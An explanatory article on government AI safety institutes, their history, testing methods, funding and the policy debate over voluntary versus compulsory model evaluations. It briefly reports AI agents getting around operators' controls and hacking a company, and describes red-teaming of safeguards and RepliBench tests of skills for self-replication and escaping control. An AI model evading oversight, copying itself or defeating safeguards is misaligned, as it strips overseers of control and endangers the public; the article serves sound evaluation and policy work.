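# Independent model evaluations and red-teaming by government AI safety institutes

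## What these institutes are and how they test models

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, mainly by testing the models companies build. It focuses mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its staff look for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as hacking a computer network or making a chemical weapon, and for weaknesses in the safeguards developers add to prevent such use. They report their findings to the developer and their own government.

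The first two institutes date from November 2023, when Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Britain turned its seven-month-old Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States set up an institute of the same name inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept its abbreviation, AISI. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in October 2026. The latest name matches an executive order that, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

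Other governments followed. Japan founded its institute in February 2024, Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre that May, and Canada and South Korea opened theirs in November. France, India and Australia announced institutes in 2025. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, belongs to the same international network. In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

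### How an institute differs from its neighbours

Companies give their models to the UK institute and the US centre under voluntary agreements. Neither body has a regulator's power to demand documents, fine a company or keep a product off the market. When the UK institute was starting its tests, techUK (2024), a trade association for British technology firms, pointed out that the institute is not a regulator and that the developer decides whether to release a system. The EU AI Office is the exception, because the EU's AI Act allows it to demand information and fine providers.

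Critics saw the lack of powers as a fault from early on. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, argued in its commentary *Safety first?* that the UK approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems are safe. It proposed putting the tests on a statutory footing and having the UK's AI Safety Institute work with each sector's regulators to evaluate AI systems in the settings where people use them.

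A standards body writes norms for how to measure something or build it well. NIST does this for AI, and its overview page, *Artificial intelligence*, describes both its guidelines and the international standards it supports as voluntary. The US centre sits inside NIST and does some of the same work. In October 2026, it issued ten voluntary practices with two federal security agencies, the NSA and CISA. They cover cases in which an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) gets around its operator's controls during training or testing. Such norms apply to every developer, while an evaluation yields a finding about one model, which can turn out badly even if its developer followed every norm.

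Developers also have their own safety teams, who know a model better than any outsider and can work on it for months, but their employer makes its money by releasing models. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding paper of November 2023, gave two further reasons for not leaving testing to developers: they had no common standard of quality or consistency for their safety research, and tests that bear on national security require secret knowledge that only governments hold.

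### The terms of testing

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, which the data company Scale AI developed in partnership with the US centre. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same knowledge serves both a useful product and a dangerous one. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered half the questions correctly, while the best reached roughly 67%.

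Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and add filters, such as one that blocks answers containing a recipe for a nerve agent. Ability and safeguards vary separately, as DualChem also illustrates. Scale's researchers found that models answered most of the questions they had themselves classed as possibly dual-use. That result concerns whether the models refuse, and it would be just as troubling in a model that got fewer answers right.

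In red-teaming, experts act as adversaries to find harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. A chemist might spend days rewording a forbidden request until the model complies. The UK institute has used two forms. In one, the expert tests how much the model helps with each step of a particular crime. In the other, the expert starts from a broad goal, such as "make a lot of money", and follows the model's suggestions. Both show in detail how a model could help a criminal, but they are so labour-intensive that testers usually try each scenario only once.

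None of this directly measures how much a model improves what people can do. To measure that, testers run a human uplift study, a controlled trial in which, for example, one group attempts a harmless laboratory task with the model's help and another attempts it with only an internet search. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. These trials are slow, and no institute could run one for every ability that worries it. But testers can use them to learn what level of ability in a model should cause concern, and then use quicker tests to check other models against that level.

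Pre-deployment testing takes place before a developer releases a model, while the developer can still change it. By May 2026, the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, including some of models that had not yet been released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Post-deployment testing takes place after release. For example, the US centre assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 as an open-weight model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, so the centre did not need permission to test it. A released model may also need another test because the developer has connected it to new tools or outsiders have found a way around its safeguards.

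Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. A tester who asks a model for attack code and grades the first reply will learn less than one who lets the model run the code, read the error message and try again.

### One evaluation from start to finish

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Safety Institute's account of its first year, describes its method. As a simplified example of the order of the steps, suppose the worry is that an unskilled person could use a new model to break into a company's network.

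The testers begin with a threat model, or risk model, which describes who might do what harm, by which steps, and where an AI model would make the difference. For a cyberattack, the steps might be to find a vulnerable machine, enter it, gain an administrator's rights and move on to the machine that holds the valuable data. From the threat model the testers try to derive a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the harm becomes so much easier that somebody ought to act. The institute wanted to fix in advance which test results would put a model over each threshold, but in 2024 it had only begun to do so. Without such a cutoff, people can reasonably disagree about whether a score of 40% is alarming.

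Testers then design tasks that simulate the steps of the attack, since they can't let a model attack a real company. A common format is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which they hide a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system. A model that produces the flag has broken in, and a short program can check the answer. If the threat model concerns a novice, the prompts should be as clumsy as a novice's, and the institute suggests copying them from recordings of novices at work. It also found that a model's performance can differ greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one area doesn't mean the model is weak in the others.

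Using exercises in place of real harm is the weakest part of the procedure. If a practice system lacks the defenders and clutter of a real one, success there overstates the danger. The practice system may also leave out an easier route that a real attacker would find. Experts in the field have to judge how good a proxy each exercise is, and outsiders can seldom check their judgement because testers keep many of the tasks secret. There is a good reason for this secrecy. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on the familiar questions without having the general ability.

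The UK institute writes and reviews its methods before a model arrives, because the developer may plan to release the model within weeks. It also drafts the report in advance, including the kinds of headline claim it expects to make. Scientists call this preregistration. It saves time and makes it harder for testers to pick measures, after seeing the results, that make the model look safer or more dangerous. The testers leave only the final prompts and settings until the model arrives, because these depend on the model.

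The developer then gives the testers access to the model. For a capability evaluation, the UK institute wants a "helpful only" version, which lacks the trained refusals, and a way to switch off the other safeguards, because testers could otherwise mistake a refusal for an inability. NIST reports that developers frequently supply the US centre with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. The testers also need to talk to the developer's engineers, who know which methods get the best performance from the model and have their own results for comparison.

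Testers now spend much of their effort on elicitation. They try different prompts and settings, may train the model further on similar problems, and build scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools, feeds the results back to it and handles errors. The number of attempts also affects the measured success rate. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The relevant figure depends on the threat model. It is 65% if the attacker can make all ten attempts, and 10% if the first failure would expose the attacker.

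Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. Testers can also make a model look stronger than it is by tuning their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so the UK institute uses separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring. In 2024 the institute conceded that it was still far from being able to claim it had found the most a determined attacker could get from a model.

Finding a hidden flag is simple to score, but an open-ended answer is difficult. Experts write a marking scheme for open-ended answers, a second AI model applies it, and testers check a share of its marks against human experts' marks. Testers can give partial credit on hard tasks, so that a model that enters the first machine and then gets stuck scores higher than one that never gets in. This lets testers see that a model is approaching the threshold before it reaches it. For agents, the end result alone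 may mislead testers. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), that an agent can book the right flight and still have made a huge mistake along the way, which a tester will miss without reading every step it took.

Testers also need a baseline to interpret a score. They compare the model with the best earlier models or with people, who may be experts or non-experts depending on the threat model. Human comparisons require care because an expert with an hour and no internet access sets a much lower bar than one with a week and all their usual tools.

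The UK institute planned three tiers of testing, with the results determining how far testers go. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they show a notable rise in ability, testers spend another week or two on manual elicitation, new attacks and some red-teaming. A large jump justifies several weeks of full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study. This plan saves scarce experts' time, but if the quick tests miss a dangerous ability, testers won't run the slower ones that might have caught it. The institute listed this as an open scientific question.

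When testing ends, the developer receives a report, ideally early enough for its engineers to fix any safeguards the testers have broken. Government officials also learn what the new model can do, and the public may see selected parts of the report. The AI Safety Institute said that such a report does not certify that a model is safe. If the model in the example breaks through the practice network, the testers know it can do so, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with their tools in the time they had.

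### Independent of whom?

Two separate things can make a tester independent, and an institute may have one without the other.

Independence from the developer means that the testers gain nothing from a good result and that the company cannot change or suppress a bad one. A government institute has an advantage because it has no product to sell. But the sequence above relies on the developer's goodwill for the version without refusals, the engineers' advice and the weeks of testing before release. Where this help is voluntary, a company that disliked the last report can offer less of it for the next model, and the testers know it. Private evaluators are even more exposed because the large AI companies, as the Associated Press noted, can limit their access and dispense with their evaluations.

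A tester is independent from politicians if the people who fund and direct it do not choose its findings or decide which ones are published. Government bodies are vulnerable to this kind of control. The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the British science department, and the US centre belongs to the Commerce Department. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST's official description of the US centre, lists among its duties serving as industry's main contact within the US government and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. These duties give the centre some reason to want American models to do well in its tests.

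In November 2026 two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had by then stopped publishing its research. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings in deference to the industry. Others argued that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which would give it more leverage with developers but also tie it more closely to the White House.

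## Why testing is proposed as the core work

Proposals for governments to test AI models predate the institutes and have become more demanding. In 2021, two researchers wanted officials to measure products already on sale. By November 2026, two members of the US Congress had introduced a bill that would have an intelligence agency examine a powerful model before its developer could release it.

### From measuring products to reviewing releases

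Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge University, and Jack Clark, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, made an early version of the case in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They pointed out that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but learned about AI mostly by consulting experts occasionally. They proposed a permanent system in which officials would repeat measurements often enough to notice changes.

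Whittlestone and Clark's main example was face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project compared commercial systems from five companies and found that they performed inconsistently for people of different genders and skin types. NIST tested more than a hundred such systems the next year and also found significant differences between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run audits like these continuously. Testing was only one part of their plan, which also had governments track research papers, computing power, spending on AI and cases of harm. They asked for no special access, and governments would test systems that any customer could buy.

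In June 2023, former Labour prime minister Tony Blair and former Conservative leader William Hague proposed a British national laboratory, provisionally called Sentinel, that would test advanced AI systems and work out how to control them (Blair and Hague, 2023, *A New National Purpose*). They used the budget of the AI company DeepMind, about £1 billion a year, as a guide to the cost, and thought it better to fund nothing than a laboratory too small to matter. Companies could begin by pledging to show Sentinel their models' code. If enough countries joined, the law could require this, and companies might have to run Sentinel's evaluations before supplying their most capable models to member governments. Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel to become the "brain" of a British regulator and later of an international one.

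The institute that Britain founded that November had a narrower job, with three functions: evaluation, safety research and the exchange of information. Its mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, but it would not be responsible for decisions to release models. The American institute announced at the same summit also relied on agreements with companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, but did not cover other frontier developers or provide for public reporting of the tests. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) gives the common reason for founding such institutes: companies' evaluations of their own models were not enough for proper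 oversight, so states needed credible external ones.

Some authors saw voluntary testing as a step towards regulation. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, described four possible institutions for frontier AI in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (written in September 2024 and posted in July 2025). They were national regulation, an international agency to monitor it, a treaty restricting trade in advanced chips, and a joint project by the United States and its allies to build the most advanced models. Testing is part of the national regulation, in a stage he calls "release gate regulation". Companies begin by sharing the results of their own safety tests. Outside bodies such as the institutes then test the models, and eventually a regulator uses their results to decide whether a company may release a potentially high-risk model. If the results are not good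 enough, the regulator can demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make testing compulsory. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require the US Department of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days. The programme would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and developers would have to provide code, training data and model parameters on request. The department would offer classified tests, with red teams as expert as sophisticated attackers. A developer that refused to take part could not release its system and would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that took part could release its model even after a terrible report. The department would use the test results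 to recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

More bills followed in 2026, particularly after OpenAI's AI agents hacked the technology company Hugging Face that summer. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several, including the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The act would require AI developers to undergo assessments by licensed private organisations, and would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". OpenAI supports the independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Senate negotiators wanted a power to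 block unsafe models and a legal duty of care for AI firms, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The American AI Security Act comes closest to Belfield's release gate. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. The agency would look for abilities that could assist serious cyberattacks or the making of chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed that June, had provided only for a voluntary review.

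### The arguments for a state tester

Five arguments recur in these proposals, and they differ in how much they prove.

One reason is that developers have an interest in favourable results. Blair and Hague wrote that competition keeps the private sector from prioritising safety. Whittlestone and Clark feared that, without government involvement, industry would capture the standards for assessing AI and "mark their own work". The UK government said in 2023 that companies ran most evaluations of the most advanced systems internally and that outsiders could not verify the results. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to run the tests, but the tester could be a university or a private firm that the developer neither chooses nor pays. A government tester may also have its own interests. The US centre, for example, has a duty to defend American technology abroad.

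Another argument is that governments cannot decide how to respond to risks they cannot measure. Hawley and Blumenthal said the purpose of their bill was to give Congress data so that it could regulate "on the basis of empirical testing". *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that without visibility into development, officials might not learn that a catastrophically dangerous model existed until a company had already released it.

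Governments already regulate AI using rough substitutes for measurement, so the claim is too strong if taken literally. The EU's AI Act and a 2023 American executive order both singled out models for extra scrutiny based on the amount of computing power used to train them. Belfield explains that governments use computing power because they often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. Officials can use it to decide which models to look at, but they need some kind of test to find out whether a particular model would help someone make a weapon. *The Closing Window* concedes that benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, often miss important abilities, and it also calls for compulsory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

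The argument from secret knowledge, which the UK government made in its founding paper, is the only one of the five that directly supports testing by the state. Gottheimer used it against relying on private testers, who he said lacked the security clearances and the capacity to replace a government review. But it applies only to some risks. A tester doesn't need a clearance to find out whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women. Even when tests involve secrets, the state has to control them, but its own employees don't have to run all of them, because it can clear outsiders for the work. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would itself have the Energy Department arrange classified assessments by third parties where feasible.

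A single tester can also compare rival models. If two companies test their own models with different questions and different amounts of elicitation, nobody can tell from the scores which model is more dangerous. The companies can't easily solve this by pooling their results, because competition law and trade secrets limit what they may share. The UK government proposed its institute as a trusted go-between for that reason. NIST's test of a hundred face recognition systems is evidence that a public body can make large comparisons. But Gender Shades, which was not a government study, had made a smaller one, and Scale AI has since compared models with its chemistry questions. A government has a clear advantage only if it can make every developer take part, and the American agreements covered only Anthropic and OpenAI.

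Finally, testing needs no new regulation. Whittlestone and Clark said that better measurement would allow governments to step in earlier and "with a lighter touch than regulation". The UK government could found its institute while promising that it was not a regulator. Ministers who use this argument avoid a long fight over legislation, and companies keep control of their releases.

### Whether political ease explains the proposal

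This last argument gives politicians a reason to favour testing whether or not testing reduces risk. It might therefore explain why people keep proposing it, with the other four arguments serving as justification.

The Ada Lovelace Institute observed in May 2024 that world leaders at Bletchley had acknowledged the need for urgent action, but that most governments other than the EU and China had then chosen not to make binding rules for advanced AI. Several of them founded safety institutes instead. In the United States, voluntary testing has also appealed to administrations that disagreed about much else. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. But the Congressional Research Service notes that his own order of June 2026 gave agencies some similar tasks, including setting up a process for measuring the cyber abilities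 of new models.

People who want regulation also propose testing, so political ease can't be the only reason for it. Belfield, Hawley and Blumenthal, and Gottheimer and Lawler would all compel companies to take part, and testing is still central to their plans. A regulator that can stop a release needs grounds for doing so, and tests can provide them. Even a ban may depend on tests. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to outlaw "artificial superintelligence", which they defined partly as systems that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. Enforcing such a ban would require measuring the performance of systems near that level.

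Compulsory testing is also politically difficult. *Review* (2025), a Chemical Facility Security News blog post on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" because developers would have to supply information or face penalties, even though the Energy Department would gain no power to regulate them. Congress had not enacted the bill by February 2026. In September, the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a committee hearing, and none of the eleven related bills that had cleared a House committee had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By contrast, Britain and the United States announced their voluntary institutes within days of each other.

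The need for measurement seems to explain better than political ease why people with such different views keep proposing tests, while political ease explains why governments have mostly adopted voluntary ones. This is an inference from the proposals and what became of them, since ministers' public reasons may not be their real ones. Testing is also attractive because it lets legislators act before deciding how dangerous AI is. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, for example, would have officials collect results first and then recommend anything from technical standards to nationalisation.

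Voluntary testing may miss important models. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review under Trump's order would leave gaps if major developers declined to join, if officials defined the covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

### When other industries use public testers

Most of the five arguments leave open whether government staff should do the testing or supervise private firms that do it. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this question by studying nine existing inspection systems, eight American and one European, including those for aircraft safety, medical software, company accounts, radio devices and the cyber security of nuclear power plants. For each system, it examines who writes the tests, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

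The study found that public bodies do more of this work when an industry has high "criticality", which combines four conditions: severe potential harm to third parties, uncertainty about the risks, high costs of checking a company's claims, and sensitive information. Nuclear plants and aircraft score highly, and government staff are heavily involved in checking them. A faulty radio device can do much less harm and there are many devices to test, so private laboratories collect and judge the evidence under government oversight. Public bodies also tend to do more where a few companies dominate the market, since there are fewer firms to inspect.

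From this pattern they derive a procedure in three steps:

1. Decide how critical a particular test is. If criticality is high, the tester must be independent of the company, so it should be a public body or someone whom a public body appoints.
2. Ask who has, or could quickly build, the staff, skill and access for the job. If there are many tests to run and they need no sensitive information, private firms may do them more efficiently.
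3. Choose the kind of tester that fits both answers.

For AI, they therefore propose dividing the work between public bodies and private firms. Public bodies should take a direct part in tests that concern critical risks such as national security, involve sensitive information and need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight could check a developer's management and most of its security, and run standard benchmarks that need only the model's answers.

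The table gives some of their figures. The score is the average of their ratings of each industry's conditions, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). These conditions include the four parts of criticality, market concentration, public attention and the rarity of the skills needed. The last column scales the public body's staff to an AI industry of $25 billion, the estimated size of the American industry in 2024.

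| What the public body checks | Average score | Public staff | Staff scaled to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security of nuclear plants | 2.66 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft | 2.43 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 2.29 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Cyber security of power grids | 1.86 | under 30 | 250–400 |
| Financial securities | 1.5 | 30 | under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | under 30 | under 30 |
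| Advanced AI | 1.7–2.86 | not given | not given |

Stein and colleagues concluded that a public body in a jurisdiction like the United States would need hundreds of people for auditing if AI stayed critical and concentrated in a few companies. A single threat could occupy up to a dozen of them. In February 2024, the British institute had about two dozen researchers (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Stein and colleagues acknowledge that scaling their estimate by revenue is crude, because the number of tests an industry needs doesn't necessarily grow with its revenue.

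A bigger difficulty is that the scores for AI span a wide range. At the low end, AI resembles industries where most auditing is private, and at the high end it scores above cyber security at nuclear plants. The procedure's result therefore depends on how dangerous AI is assumed to be, and a government that doubts the danger could use it to justify a small institute. Stein and colleagues also describe what governments do in the nine cases without measuring whether it works. They don't claim to have shown cause and effect, and governments may have chosen public inspectors for aircraft for historical or political reasons.

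Their evidence does suggest why a government might test models itself for a while, even if it planned to hand the job over later. In aviation and health care, public bodies learned from years of access to companies' information and could then write more standardised guidelines, which private auditors eventually applied. A government that hired private testers from the start might never learn enough to judge the testers' work.

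### Safe models and safe products

The Ada Lovelace Institute objected in 2024 that tests of models don't show whether products are safe. It had interviewed dozens of people who worked on evaluations or on safety in industries such as pharmaceuticals, and it gave three reasons.

The tests are weak. A developer can train a model on the questions that testers will use, or choose tests that the model does well on. Existing methods also cover some risks better than others and are particularly poor at detecting effects on minority groups.

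Testers may examine a different version of a model from the one people use. Small changes to a product can alter the model's behaviour unpredictably and override its safety features. The institute described this as a possible "bait-and-switch", in which government testers approve one model and billions of people use another.

Safety also depends on how a model is used. A regulator assessing a new cancer drug knows roughly who will take it and for what. A general-purpose model may end up in a search engine or a hospital, where users will behave differently, so testing the model alone reveals little about either product.

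The UK government had already accepted part of this. It did not intend its institute to certify models as safe, and its founding paper presented evaluations as an early warning of the most worrying risks. The objection is somewhat weaker against evaluations used for that purpose. If a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, officials have reason to worry before they know which products will contain it. But a model that shows no dangerous ability in any weapons test may still give dangerous advice to a patient.

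Later versions pose a harder problem, because they may have abilities that the tested version lacked. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would require a new review after a substantial modification, but the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that small changes can matter too. Whittlestone and Clark had already noted in 2021 that developers frequently update AI systems, and they wanted governments to keep checking the ones in use. The institutes put more effort into testing before release than into these continued checks.

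The Ada Lovelace Institute also argued that evaluations were "meaningless" unless regulators could block the release of a dangerous model or remove an unsafe product from the market. It estimated that an effective regulatory system would cost more than £100 million a year, perhaps funded in part by a levy on the industry. "Meaningless" goes too far, because a developer can repair a safeguard after testers break it even if no law requires it to. But the institute is right that a voluntary tester has no remedy when the developer ignores the result. Its associate director, Andrew Strait, was more moderate that July, saying in UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI* that evaluations are worth investing in but "should be part of a broader AI governance toolkit".

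### Duplication and delay

The opposite complaint is that governments would test too much. Developers already evaluate their models, so a state tester repeats some of their work, and a compulsory review could delay a product while competitors sell theirs. President Trump made a broader version of this complaint in September 2026, when he wrote that AI regulation, "if strongly implemented", would drive the companies into bankruptcy. Stein and colleagues see a trade-off. They want audits to be accurate while keeping cost and delay low, and they note that the most independent auditors may be less efficient and flexible than private ones.

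An independent check is meant to repeat some of the developer's work. If outsiders can't verify a developer's result, they can only trust it or run a test of their own. Governments can still avoid repeating tests that add little. The division of labour that Stein and colleagues propose would help, because government staff would concentrate on dangers that require secret knowledge or deep access to test.

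Belfield answers the worry about delay by arguing that it would affect few companies. In 2024 he expected only a handful to train frontier models, each once or twice a year, and he thought compliance would cost a small fraction of what development does. Smaller projects would fall below the threshold of computing power and be exempt. However, he was counting training runs, and a company can release several versions of a model from one run. If each version needs a new test, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism implies, the delays add up. But a government that tests only the first version may know little about the product people use.

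Gottheimer and Lawler would give the NSA 30 days for its review, with a possible extension of another 30, and let the developer release the model if the government failed to finish in time. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but an agency with too few testers would let dangerous models through unexamined. The deadline therefore makes the staffing estimates of Stein and colleagues more important. Sixty days may be plenty for a dozen specialists working on one threat, but far too little if they have to cover every threat in several models at once.

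## The UK institute's testing programme

Britain's AI Security Institute runs one of the largest government programmes for testing AI. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. It has since tested newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as posts on its blog show.

### Place in government, money and staff

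The AI Security Institute is part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of the government. It was a directorate of the science department until July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government abolished that department. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had already become the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025. The institute can therefore report its findings more directly to the top of government, but its testers also work close to politicians whose policies those findings might call into question.

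Leung used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* describes his appointment as cementing the institute's focus on national security.

In June 2026 the institute had £66 million a year and priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page. The government had given it £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review (Civil Service World, *Spending Review*). In October 2026 the finance ministry announced another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, but its announcement does not specify how many years the money has to cover (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The US centre will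 receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The British budget is about $88 million at the newspaper's exchange rate.

The institute reported having more than 100 technical staff in June 2026, plus policy and operations teams, while The New York Times put its whole workforce at roughly 100. Both figures are several times the two dozen researchers it had in February 2024, but below the hundreds of people that Stein and colleagues thought an American public body would need for auditing.

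Technical staff receive a base salary and a "technical talent allowance", according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. The allowance is ordinary pay, except that the employer's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base salary. Applicants for technical jobs take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for these jobs and sponsor their visas, but its other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules.

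Security clearance is harder for new arrivals to get. The two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every job needs vetting, so a researcher from California can start on general tests soon after arriving, but may have to wait years for access to the secret knowledge that distinguishes government testers from others.

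### Choosing models and risks

In October 2024 the AI Security Institute said it had focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general ability, because it could learn most from them about where AI was heading. It also tests models that anyone can download, to see how quickly abilities spread. In 2025 it used other organisations' data to estimate that these models were four to eight months behind the best private ones.

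A rule based on general ability can miss a model that is weak at most tasks but good at a dangerous one. The institute has begun to study such specialised models. In October 2026 it published work on models of proteins, and on whether an AI coding agent could rebuild a biological tool from the paper describing it. If agents can do this, a developer gains less by restricting access to the original tool.

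The choice also depends on what companies and foreign governments allow. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them, but in October a British minister said Britain had kept its access (The Tribune, *Build machines that serve us*).

The institute focuses first on risks of severe harm to national security or public safety. It tests whether models could assist with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and whether they have the skills to escape human control. It also tests the safeguards companies build and studies how AI affects the people who use it.

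In February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle changed the scope of the institute's work and replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. He said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that its scientists were "not looking into freedom of speech" or deciding what counted as bias or discrimination. The institute also gained a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* lists fraud and child sexual abuse among the crimes the new name was meant to cover.

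The Ada Lovelace Institute had complained the year before that existing tests were particularly poor at detecting effects on minority groups. After Kyle's speech, it was government policy to leave that gap unfilled. The remit otherwise narrowed less than the new name implies, because the UK institute still studies political persuasion, emotional reliance on chatbots and how much AI helps office workers with common tasks.

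### How the methods divide the work

The institute uses automated question sets to test models broadly. It has one set for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. AI models mark the answers, so testers can put the same questions to every new model and compare it with models from 2022. Specialists with doctorates or similar experience averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

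Someone who can answer such questions may still be unable to plan an experiment, so the institute also sets long-form tasks in which a model writes a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. AI graders mark each protocol from 1 to 10, and a mark below 5 means the protocol lacks at least one essential component. The institute checked these marks by trying some of the protocols in a laboratory.

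Experts test models in more depth where a fixed list of questions would be too predictable, mainly by attacking safeguards. Agent tasks require a model to carry out work instead of describing it. One collection, RepliBench, has 20 evaluations of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. One task requires the model to pass a financial service's identity checks, and another requires it to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

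The AI Security Institute also runs human uplift studies. In one, non-experts wrote protocols for viral recovery, a procedure for obtaining live virus in a laboratory. One group could use frontier models and the other had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher in the group with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The 4.7 is a ratio of odds, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so it doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If, for example, 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, their odds would have been 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 0.52, or a success rate of 34%, with a confidence interval of roughly 24% to 47%. That effect is large, but it applies to writing the instructions, which is easier than following them. In other internal studies, novices with a model's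 help succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is weaker evidence, because the keenest participants may have both asked more questions and worked more carefully.

The institute also studied how people use chatbots to learn about politics. It surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters about the week before the 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had used one to research election topics, equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters. In two randomised trials, the institute then made a similar comparison between people who researched political issues by talking to an AI model and people who searched the internet. Both groups came to believe more accurate information and less misinformation, by almost exactly the same amount.

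That result applies to people who go to a chatbot for information. It offers little reassurance about models trained to change people's minds, which a campaign could build. In separate experiments, the institute measured participants' political attitudes before and after they talked to various models. Larger models were more persuasive, but training for persuasion made more difference than size, and with it small open models could rival large commercial ones. The same techniques tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

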